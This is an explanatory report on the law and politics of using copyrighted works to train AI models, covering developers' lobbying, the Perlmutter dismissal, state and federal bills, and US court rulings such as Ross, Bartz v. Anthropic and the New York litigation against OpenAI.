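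Chinese law does restrict training, at least on paper. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, required developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property rights and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The Copyright Law, as amended in 2020, lists the uses it permits without a licence, none of them specifically for text and data mining.

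Two Chinese courts ruled against companies in AI copyright cases in 2024, but neither settled whether training a general model infringes copyright. In February the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay damages because its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, since the company had not trained the model itself. Later that year a Hangzhou court held a platform liable for helping users infringe copyright in the same character, but suggested that judges should be more lenient about training than about output.

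The developers have a stronger complaint about enforcement. To enforce its copyright against a Chinese company, a New York publisher would have to discover what the company had trained on and then sue in China. The Justice Department's filing likewise refers to countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law".

Even so, the argument holds only if licence fees would be large enough to change who leads. The Justice Department says that fees would at least "hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage, but it does not estimate how much. If data stays near 1% of spending, access to chips and electricity will matter far more. And if paying for data is a handicap, so is paying for anything else a rival might steal, yet few people would accept that as a reason to abolish patents.

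### Will training move abroad?

The United Kingdom is a useful test because its law generally requires permission and Parliament ordered the government to study the economics. The government knows of no frontier model trained in UK data centres and concludes that existing law "effectively prohibits" training foundation models there. UK-based companies produced about 11% of the world's "notable models" in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025.

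This is the best evidence developers have, but copyright is only one possible explanation. UK law did not become stricter over the period, and in 2014 it gained an exception for non-commercial research. The same law may still be a greater obstacle now, since models need far more data than they did in 2010. The government also mentions expensive energy and limited computing power.

Jobs have not moved abroad with model training as much as the warnings suggest. People in the UK working on frontier models that are trained elsewhere added about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. The whole UK AI sector added £12 billion, more than double the previous year's figure. In one survey, about a third of UK AI start-ups were considering relocation, but they mostly cited funding and bigger markets. Just over 10% mentioned regulation, which covers much more than copyright.

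International comparisons weakly support the developers' argument. One American study associated fair-use regimes with 5.25% higher research spending by technology and hardware firms. CCIA presented figures showing more AI investment in countries with flexible copyright, but the UK government cautions that this does not imply causation. Countries with fair use include the United States, which also has the deepest capital markets and most of the largest technology companies, and these could also explain the higher spending.

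Research by Goldberg and Lam in 2025 suggests that overly permissive copyright could reduce the supply of human work that later models depend on. In a theoretical model from the same year, Yang and Zhang found that lenient rules improve AI when existing data is plentiful but hold it back when developers need new work.

The UK government declined to put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any of its four options, and chose none of them. It could not say how quickly licensing would grow, how many rights holders would use an opt-out or how much copyright slows the adoption of AI. Its often-quoted figure of £55–140 billion is an estimate of what adopting AI might add to the economy in 2030, and its figure of £20–90 billion is a projection of the AI sector's size. Neither estimates the gain from a copyright exception, and lobbyists who present them that way are misusing them.

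A country can also apply its rules to sales instead of training. The EU's AI Act applies European copyright standards to any provider that sells there, wherever it trained its model, as The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers’ copyright fight* (2026) notes. Moving the data centre does not exempt a developer from such a rule, but withholding the product does. Meta kept a Llama model out of the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. But the UK government has not seen leading developers withdraw models over the EU's transparency requirements.

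### Are rights holders losing income?

Rights holders' claims of harm need the same scrutiny as developers' arguments. Rights holders say that chatbots replace their work, that machine-written books and articles dilute the market, and that developers owe them licence fees.

OpenAI hired economists to test the first two claims. Gregory Leonard compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not used in training, and found no statistically significant difference. Avi Goldfarb studied individual users and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites any less. OpenAI says the plaintiffs criticised both studies but produced no empirical analysis of their own.

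These are the most direct tests available, but one side paid for them. Leonard's comparison would also miss the harm if machine-written novels take readers from novelists in general, because books outside the training data would suffer as much as books in it. His sample also includes books by some of the world's most famous authors, and readers looking for John Grisham are unlikely to settle for an unknown substitute. A romance writer self-published on Amazon might fare very differently.

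The publishers' public evidence is mostly indirect because many of their figures are hidden in the court record. They cite an estimate that in June 2025 OpenAI collected 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. These ratios show how little traffic publishers get in return, but not how much they have lost. PPC Land also refers to a randomised study in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. This is much better evidence of harm, but it concerns search summaries, not training.

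Company accounts don't settle the question. The *New York Times* reported that its digital advertising revenue grew 20.7% in the second quarter of 2026. A day later, Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, wrote $54.8 million off the value of its health sites as advertising fell. Neither company's results separate the effect of AI from other causes.

The evidence for broader claims is weaker still. In one survey cited by the UK government, 99% of creators said developers had scraped their work without consent. In another survey, 22% of visual artists had identified their work in training data and 63% were unsure. Neither survey measured income. Britain's creative industries are worth £146 billion a year, but £62 billion of that comes from software and computer services, which include much of the AI sector.

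The claim for lost licence fees is partly circular, as OpenAI points out, because a rights holder loses a fee only if the law entitles it to one. That objection is less persuasive in practice because licensing is growing and some developers already pay. But current fees would not replace the income publishers fear losing. The *New York Times* spends close to $2 billion a year producing its journalism, and Amazon's payment covers about 1% of that.

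## What have developers asked of the US government on copyright, and what have they got?

Developers have mainly asked the US government to agree that fair use already covers training. In their submissions, neither OpenAI nor Google asked Congress for an exemption from copyright, though much of the press reported in 2025 that they wanted one. President Trump and his officials have since sided with the developers. The Copyright Office agreed with the developers only in part, and Congress has not legislated for either side.

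### The 2023 comments

In a consultation opened in 2019, the US Patent and Trademark Office asked whether copyright law dealt adequately with AI systems that learn from copyrighted works. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI replied in its *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection* that "Under current law, training AI systems constitutes fair use."

The Copyright Office opened a much larger inquiry in August 2023 with the notice *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), partly to find out whether Congress or regulators needed to act. By early November it had received more than 9,700 comments. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Stability AI all argued that fair use covers training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023).

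The developers presented their request as keeping the law as it was. Anthropic wrote that courts had accepted similar uses before and that training "should continue to be considered lawful". Google argued that training would raise no copyright questions if developers could do it without making copies, since anyone may learn facts and ideas from a book. Meta opposed a licensing scheme, saying it would "cause chaos" if imposed so late and would pay each rights holder very little.

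In *Comments of a16z* (2023), Andreessen Horowitz said investors had put "billions and billions of dollars" into AI on the understanding that the law permits any copying needed to extract statistical facts. The firm asked the Copyright Office to trust the existing balance in copyright law and warned against "rushing to pass legislation". In October 2023, however, no US court had yet decided whether training a generative model was fair use. Investors could reasonably expect courts to follow precedent, but they were betting on future rulings and did not have a settled right.

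The precedents a16z cited give it some support. Courts allowed companies to copy whole works to build image search, book search and a video game emulator. The emulator case helps a16z most on competition, because Connectix copied Sony's software to make a product that competed with the PlayStation. However, Connectix copied the software to find out how it worked, and copyright protects functional code less strongly than it protects novels.

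According to a16z, Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights, had acknowledged at a House hearing that September that a compulsory licensing scheme would be impossible to administer. The firm also pointed to the Office's trouble matching royalties to owners under the Music Modernization Act, a 2018 law on music streaming. That system covers about 25 million musical works, whereas a16z put the number of works in AI training data in the billions.

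Rights holders replied in December. In its *Reply Comments*, the Association of American Publishers (2023) declared "forceful opposition" to what technology companies and their investors had said. Copyright Alliance (2023) complained that developers were relying on old cases about transformative use. In May 2023 the Supreme Court had ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince, and the Alliance read the decision as confirming that a transformative purpose does not settle whether a use is fair. Both sides claimed to be defending existing law, but they disagreed about how the Warhol ruling affected it.

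OpenAI also met the Office in May 2024. In a follow-up letter, OpenAI (2024) said it excluded websites that copyright owners had reported for hosting infringing material. It also explained why it pays some publishers even though it believes it can train without paying. It said it does not sign deals solely for publicly available data, but pays for private archives and for uses "that would exceed fair use", such as showing long excerpts to users. This explanation answers the claim by rights holders that OpenAI's contracts are an admission that training requires a licence, but not the separate argument that the contracts show a working market, which matters under the fourth fair use factor.

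### Did OpenAI and Google ask for an exemption?

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a statement of the new administration's policy. OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page response on 13 March. In the section on copyright, the company asked the government to do four things:

- Shape international discussions on copyright and AI, and stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American AI companies.
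- Assess how much data American developers can get, and whether other countries are restricting it.
- Open up more data that the government holds or supports. OpenAI said this would matter all the more if changes to copyright law limited what American developers could train on.
- Monitor policy debates and lawsuits at home, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

None of the four requests is for a new copyright exception, and the government could start on all of them without changing copyright law. OpenAI says in a footnote that overriding state AI laws would take an act of Congress, but it includes no such note in the copyright section. The third request looks like a fallback in case OpenAI loses on fair use.

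Engadget's headline, *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*, therefore gets the companies' wording wrong. Axios' *AI firms push to use copyrighted content freely* was closer in saying that the companies wanted "executive or legislative action" to guarantee their ability to train.

One passage does support the press's reading. In its introduction, OpenAI lists the United States among the democracies "that do not clearly protect AI training by statute" and says China benefits from this. But six pages later it says that American copyright law, including fair use, protects transformative uses and that its training falls under fair use. OpenAI would probably welcome a statute, but it was defending lawsuits, and asking for a new exception could have suggested that existing law did not allow the training it had already done.

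Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent the same day, is less specific. Google asked the government to ensure access to "openly available data that enable fair learning", and praised "fair use and text-and-data mining exceptions". The United States has no text and data mining exception, so Google may have been hinting that it wanted one, but it did not ask Congress for one. It was more direct about the benefit to developers, who avoid "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". Google asked for similar leeway in privacy law.

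The next day, a coalition called AI Progress (2025) wrote to stress the "essential role" of existing copyright law. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that generally does not have to disclose its donors publicly.

According to Axios, Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, accused OpenAI of "loosening standards for everyone else’s creative IP". Her accusation assumes that current standards forbid training, which is the point in dispute. More than 400 entertainers, including Paul McCartney and Ben Stiller, signed a letter saying that their industry supports 2.3 million American jobs. That figure measures the size of the industry, not how many jobs training puts at risk.

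### The Copyright Office's answer

On 9 May 2025, the Office released a pre-publication version of its report on training. In a passage quoted on Kip Currier's copyright blog, it concluded that various uses of works in training "are likely to be transformative". Whether they are fair depends on which works a developer used, where it got them, what it used them for and how it controls the model's output.

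The Office described a range of cases. At one end, training a model for non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the model cannot reproduce the works. At the other, copying from pirate sites to generate material that competes with the originals is unlikely to be fair use when licences are reasonably available. The Office also accepted the theory that machine-written works can harm authors by flooding the market, known as market dilution, but acknowledged that courts had little experience with it.

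The Copyright Office declined to accept developers' position that training is generally fair use, but it did not give rights holders a finding that training generally infringes either. Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, called the report "very even keeled". He had reason to be pleased, since a case-by-case approach lets his members' lawsuits continue. Developers did better on legislation. The Office recommended that the government let the licensing market develop without intervening for now, so it proposed no compulsory licence or other new payment rule.

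Judges may follow the report if they find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. As of July 2026, the Office had not issued a final version. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought formal publication could help plaintiffs in AI cases and had become more likely because Perlmutter was still in charge.

### The dismissal of Shira Perlmutter

President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library, released its report the next day, and on 10 May the administration fired Perlmutter. It named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian and another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, as acting Register.

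Perlmutter sued. The administration argues that the Register exercises executive power and that the president must therefore be able to remove her. Perlmutter argues that only a lawfully appointed Librarian can remove her, and that Blanche was not one. The district judge, Timothy Kelly, refused to reinstate her while the case continued. In September 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to reinstate her during that time. Publishers Weekly (2025) noted that President Biden had appointed both judges in the majority, and that Trump had appointed the dissenter and Kelly.

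The administration went to the Supreme Court on 27 October 2025. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices postponed a decision until they had ruled on Trump's attempts to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission and a governor of the Federal Reserve. On 30 June 2026 they let Perlmutter stay in office for the time being, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026).

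That order did not decide whether the dismissal was legal. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) noted that the Trade Commission ruling had expanded the president's power to remove officials, which could hurt Perlmutter when a court does decide. Kelly had planned to hear arguments on the main issue in November 2025, but a government shutdown disrupted that plan, according to Copyright Alliance's *Copyright Cases*. In July 2026 he asked both sides for further briefs, according to Reid's *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026). By early October the administration had gone back to the D.C. Circuit to ask it to allow her removal while the case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

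No public evidence shows that an AI developer asked for Perlmutter's dismissal. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the report played a part, and SCOTUSblog describes its recommendations as ones "with which Trump allegedly disagreed". Even if he did disagree, he could have done so without any company's influence, and he had begun replacing the Library's leadership a day before the report came out. OpenAI's copyright requests from March do not mention the Copyright Office, but a company would be unlikely to request a dismissal in a public filing. Developers have gained little from the dismissal so far, since the report remains available and Perlmutter is still in her job.

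A bill in the House, H.R. 6028, would make her successors presidential appointees. At present, the president nominates the Librarian, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the Librarian appoints the Register. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026) reported that a congressional committee had approved a bill on the Register's appointment that month, most likely H.R. 6028.

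In 2017, before the dispute over AI, the House voted 378 to 48 for a bill to make the Register of Copyrights a presidential appointee. The film and music industries supported the bill, but the Senate never passed it. Rights holders hoped then that the change would make the Copyright Office more independent of the Library of Congress. Today it would give more influence to whichever side has the president's support, which on training is currently the developers. The Register mainly advises, but every three years she also recommends exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, which can affect who gets access to works for data mining.

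### What the White House gave

On 23 July 2025, the day he launched the AI Action Plan, Trump said that paying for every work was "not doable". The plan made no recommendation on whether training is fair use, but it called for the government to build and open up scientific datasets, which is close to OpenAI's third request.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations that left fair use to the courts and proposed no new exception. But it also said it believed that training does not inherently break the law, which gave developers official support without the risk of a vote in Congress, where rights holders have allies in both parties.

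Of the developers' requests, the government has come closest to granting OpenAI's request that it weigh in on copyright lawsuits. In 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's position in the New York litigation.

OpenAI may have helped to bring this about, but the administration had already declared American dominance in AI to be its aim. OpenAI opened its March 2025 submission with a quotation from an executive order that Trump had signed in January, and both OpenAI and Google quoted a speech that Vice President Vance gave in Paris in February. The companies proposed a copyright policy that fitted the administration's aim, and it's hard to know whether officials would have reached the same policy without them.

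The speech, the recommendations and the court filing don't change the law. They can influence judges, but judges can disagree with them, and a later administration can reverse them.

### Bills to require consent or disclosure

Rights holders have found sponsors in both parties for bills that would restrict AI training on copyrighted work. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act two days before Trump's remark. Its copyright half would let people sue a company that uses their copyrighted work to train AI without their express prior consent. This new right would be separate from an ordinary infringement claim, so a developer that won on fair use might still lose under the new law.

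The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch first introduced in 2024, is much narrower. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena. The developer would then have to produce records that identify the works it used. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the works. The developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, so the bill is compatible with developers' view of the law. But the bill would make lawsuits easier to start, because owners often cannot tell whether a training set includes their work.

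As a House member in April 2024, Adam Schiff took a third approach by proposing that developers give the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model.

CCIA's general opposition to licensing requirements plainly covers the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Congress was still working on copyright before the midterm elections, and Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, described "significant movements" on several bills. But Congress has passed none of the three proposals above, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Most bills fail, so developers' lobbying may have had little to do with the proposals not passing.

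California has gone further with AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering its sources, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech.

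A novelist can learn from a summary of this kind that a developer trained on copyrighted books, but not whether hers was one of them. AB 412, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they know they used and answer rights holders who ask. Chamber of Progress, the trade group that has OpenAI as a partner, and the EFF both opposed it. The EFF argued that start-ups could not afford to comply and that the largest companies would benefit.

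| Measure | Main effect | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Right to sue over training without consent | Introduced July 2025; not enacted |
| TRAIN Act | Subpoenas for training records | Reintroduced July 2025; not enacted |
| H.R. 6028 | President appoints the Register | Probably approved in committee, May 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | In force since 1 January 2026 |
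| California AB 412 | Answers to individual rights holders | Passed the Assembly in 2025; pending in the Senate that December |

On 8 December 2025, OpenAI's Mark Gray testified against requiring developers to answer individual rights holders. He pointed to growing cooperation between the two groups, citing OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press and its work to show users more excerpts from original news sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tells Calif. to Nix Copyright Disclosure* (2025).

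Those examples are a poor answer to the proposal. The Associated Press is a large organisation that could negotiate without a disclosure law, while a self-published author may never learn that their work was used. The cost of compliance is a better objection, since no register links most web pages to their copyright owners. That objection is much weaker for books, which usually carry a title, an author's name and an ISBN that a developer could search for.

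## Are US courts granting what Congress has not?

Congress has passed no statute on AI training, so judges are setting the rules. A developer that wins on fair use needs no exception from Congress, because fair use does not infringe copyright. A developer that loses may owe damages for every work in the case, and would then have to buy licences or ask Congress to change the law.

US courts have so far given AI developers part of what they want. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them. But the judge in the Anthropic case held that the company had no right to build a library of pirated books, and the judge in the Meta case warned that developers would often need permission. An appeals court in Philadelphia has since rejected a fair use defence from a legal search company. The largest case, against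 OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, is undecided.

### The rulings, factor by factor

Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. To train the software to match questions with passages, a contractor wrote about 25,000 practice memos. It based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for the Westlaw database. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

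The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. It was the first US appeals court to decide a fair use dispute over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the court, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

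In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, but it had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use, as was scanning the books Anthropic had paid for, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models.

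The Ross column follows *Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense*, the law firm Klehr Harrison's summary of the 2025 ruling. Each cell shows which side the factor favoured.

| Factor | Ross (2025) | Anthropic, training | Anthropic, pirated library | Meta, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Rights holder | Developer | Rights holder | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer | Rights holder | Rights holder | Rights holder |
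| Amount taken | Developer | Developer | Rights holder | Developer |
| Market effect | Rights holder | Developer | Rights holder | Developer, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

Purpose and market effect decided all the cases, and the second factor made little difference. It favored Ross, because a headnote is much less creative than a novel, but Ross still lost.

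Montgomery-Reeves's own summary of the holding in the Ross appeal is narrower than the reading in Mills (2026), *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, that training is never fair use once a licensing market exists or is emerging. Her summary rests on Ross's aim of competing directly with Westlaw and on how similar its purpose was to Westlaw's. Ross's system also generated no text of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

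Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to how the court handled merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If there are only a few ways to state a point of law in one sentence, Thomson Reuters arguably shouldn't hold the copyright in any of them.

### Pirated sources

Alsup and Chhabria agreed that training a language model is highly transformative. They disagreed about how much that excuses.

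Alsup treated getting a book and training on it as separate acts. Anthropic had kept pirated books that it might never train on, and he doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought. Chhabria saw the download as a step towards training and judged it by that purpose. He accepted that piracy could still count against a developer, for instance if its downloads helped keep the pirate sites going, but the authors had not shown this. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users upload as they download.

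Developers can comply with Alsup's approach cheaply, even though it sounds stricter. They can buy one second-hand copy of each book, scan it and train on it without asking permission. Authors would get nothing, because second-hand sales pay no royalty.

Both approaches have supporters in the New York case, where OpenAI's use of Library Genesis is an issue. Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its amicus brief that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag (2026) argues in another amicus brief that the source of the books should count under the fourth factor, market harm, and not as a distinct use that needs its own defence. Sag's position is closer to Chhabria's approach and better for OpenAI.

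### The Anthropic settlement

After the June ruling, only the pirated library was left for trial. Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a class of copyright owners, which greatly increased the potential damages. US law allows a court to award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. For the roughly 482,000 works that ended up in the settlement, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion.

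Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a work before lawyers' fees. The payment was under 1% of the $183 billion valuation at which the company had just raised money.

A book qualified only if Anthropic had downloaded it from Library Genesis or a similar site called Pirate Library Mirror, and it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. The owner must also have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. An author who never registered a book gets nothing for it, even if Anthropic pirated it. Many of the seven million files were duplicates or failed these tests, so the number of listed works is about 7% of the number of files.

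Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners gave up claims over what it had done with the listed books up to 25 August 2025, including training on them. They kept any claims about Claude's output and about later conduct, and Anthropic did not get a licence for future training. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and final approval came in July 2026, according to Mills.

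The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training. Developers can therefore keep citing that ruling, although it binds no other judge. Rights holders have a reason to focus on how developers obtained their training data. In October 2026 Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic partly for bypassing technical protections, which US law treats as a separate wrong from copying. Courts have not settled whether fair use is a defence to bypassing them.

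### Can a model harm an author without copying her?

Chhabria considered three ways Meta's training might have hurt the authors. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books, but in Meta's tests it produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. The second was that the authors might lose licence fees for training. He rejected this argument as circular, and Alsup also refused to count such fees. The trial courts do conflict on this point, because Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for training data against Ross.

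The remaining possibility was market dilution, the harm from a flood of competing works that don't copy the originals. Chhabria thought this argument would often defeat fair use. The statute requires courts to consider how a use affects the market for the original, and doesn't limit this to harm from works that resemble it. But the plaintiffs had barely raised the point and offered no real evidence, so Meta won.

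The Justice Department calls the theory "deeply flawed", according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), a post on a blog that follows these cases. The department argues that a model's output is a separate use from its training, so a court should not count the effects of output when it judges training. It also argues that a new work in the same genre does no harm that copyright recognises unless it is substantially similar to the old one.

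The argument about separate uses is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Department's case. To show that training is transformative, the Department cites what the finished model can do, such as editing an email, translating a passage or writing a skit, all of which are outputs. If a court may count the benefits of outputs under the first factor, it's odd to exclude their harms under the fourth.

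The point about genres is better, because copyright does not protect writers from ordinary competition. It would also be very hard to say which of several million books in a training set caused one novelist to lose a sale. Sag argues in his brief that individual rights are a poor fit for such collective harms. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, a blog post on the Department's filing, Sag (2026) adds that Chhabria's remarks were dicta, meaning they were not needed for the result, and that neither side had briefed the question. Even so, he does not go as far as the Department, and accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" might count as market harm in the right circumstances.

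If Judge Sidney Stein accepts the theory in New York, the outcome will depend on evidence, and OpenAI has already commissioned economists who found no measurable loss.

### The New York case

The litigation combines about a dozen suits, which were brought together in Stein's court in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. Neither the California rulings nor the Third Circuit's binds him, because New York is in a different circuit.

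The two sides in the news cases answered each other's motions on 23 October. The publishers argue that training and retrieval both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). They also rely on the Supreme Court's Warhol ruling, under which a copier may have to justify using a particular work. They say the defendants' experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise.

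That admission helps the publishers, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A model could probably do without news, novels or any other single category of work, though not without all of them at once, and every rights holder can make the same argument about its own share.

OpenAI's reply accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers' motion covers only training, so if Judge Stein separates the two, much of the evidence about chatbots replacing newspapers may not count against training.

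OpenAI and the publishers also disagree about consent. OpenAI says it used data from Common Crawl, which has its own robots.txt policy. It also says it filtered out the publishers' sites with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls. The publishers answer that copyright is not an opt-out system, and that they objected anyway through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing.

The publishers want damages for each article, but OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles and whether the owners registered them. At the $750 minimum, damages for 10.8 million articles would total $8.1 billion, more than five times the Anthropic settlement.

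Stein had not ruled by 11 November 2026, according to Hendrix. He could decide for either side, rule separately on training and retrieval, or find that disputed facts require a trial. The losing side could eventually appeal a final judgment to the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, so his decision is unlikely to be the last.

### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September the Justice Department filed its statement of interest under a law that lets it speak for the United States in other people's lawsuits. It did not need the judge's permission, as an ordinary amicus would. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the filing as apparently the first direct federal intervention in the AI training cases. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*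 (2026) reports that the Department addressed the *New York Times*'s claims but said its reasoning also applied to the suits by book authors and publishers.

Much of the statement is about policy. The Department says that rules hampering the American AI industry would "threaten national security" and help foreign rivals that have no such rules. It also warns that licence fees would create an "oligopoly on LLM training".

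Yet the Department also tells Stein that Congress should decide whether to rewrite copyright principles for AI, according to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*. Those positions are consistent only if existing law already allows training, which is the question Stein has to decide. If the law is unclear, the Department is asking a judge to weigh national security and industrial policy, which Congress is better placed to do.

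Graham James, the *New York Times*'s spokesperson, replied that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies that simply needed to pay fairly, The Next Web reported. Licence fees would not shut out Microsoft, one of the defendants, but his reply doesn't address the Department's worry that they would shut out small developers. Vivek Shah, who heads Ziff Davis, another plaintiff, called the government's argument muddled because the Department complains that licensing is cumbersome without saying whether it is feasible.

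The filing surprised the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, according to sources quoted by Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*. They also noted that no career antitrust lawyers had signed it, although it makes an argument about competition. Sag observed that the Associate Attorney General and that official's senior counsel had signed it. He agrees with most of the statement and calls it "a huge victory for OpenAI", but points out that the judge can ignore it.

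How the statement was written affects its weight. Judges listen to the government partly because it can draw on expert agencies, but the agency that knows most about copyright had published a more cautious view in 2025 and apparently had no part in the filing. OpenAI had asked the White House to give its views on such cases, but there is no public record that it asked for this statement or helped write it.

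### Amicus briefs as organised influence

Anyone may ask to advise a court by filing an amicus brief. The law does not treat these briefs as lobbying, so lobbying reports do not include their cost. The 56 briefs in the New York case come largely from organisations that also lobby legislators.

Hendrix lists the plaintiffs' supporters as the News/Media Alliance, the Association of American Publishers, the RIAA, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the screenwriters' unions, the filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. He lists CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the EFF and several library associations as supporters of OpenAI and Microsoft. Representatives Jamie Raskin and Jerrold Nadler are also advising the judge, on a question that Congress could settle.

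On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings, including the Justice Department's. Rijo noted that it mentioned no brief on the publishers' side and left out the Wikimedia Foundation's, which supports OpenAI only on training. OpenAI did quote Sag, whose brief formally supports neither party, though he argues firmly that training is fair use.

Some of the 20 have financial ties to OpenAI. Khosla Ventures was an early investor, and Chamber of Progress counts OpenAI among its partners. AI Progress generally does not have to name its donors. The American Council of the Blind filed together with library groups and two technology trade associations. People who rely on accessible copies have their own reasons to defend fair use, and there is no evidence that a developer paid for the council's support.

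The briefs disclose little about their funding. Sag states that no party's lawyers wrote his brief and that nobody else gave money intended to fund it. A trade association funded by its members' annual fees could often truthfully say the same, because those fees pay for the whole organisation rather than a particular brief.

The same groups have already made most of these arguments to officials. In 2023 Copyright Alliance told the Copyright Office that the Warhol ruling had weakened the precedents developers favour, and it makes the same argument to Judge Stein in a section of its 2026 brief. CCIA has urged the government not to narrow fair use, and tells the court that training is "among the most clearly transformative uses" any court has considered. Repetition doesn't make either argument wrong, but the 56 briefs are not all independent opinions.

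Many of OpenAI's supporters had backed Ross a year earlier. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, Chamber of Progress, and NetChoice asked the Third Circuit to reverse the ruling against Ross in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) did the same, joined by library associations, the Internet Archive and Public Knowledge. Ross had closed in 2021, which suggests these groups cared more about the precedent than about the company.

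Academics were divided in that appeal as well. Sag and other copyright professors supported Ross. Fifteen law professors supported Thomson Reuters in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), which argued that unlicensed training harms a market for training licences. Ross received nearly a dozen supporting briefs, according to Law360's *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, but lost on both questions the appeals court decided.

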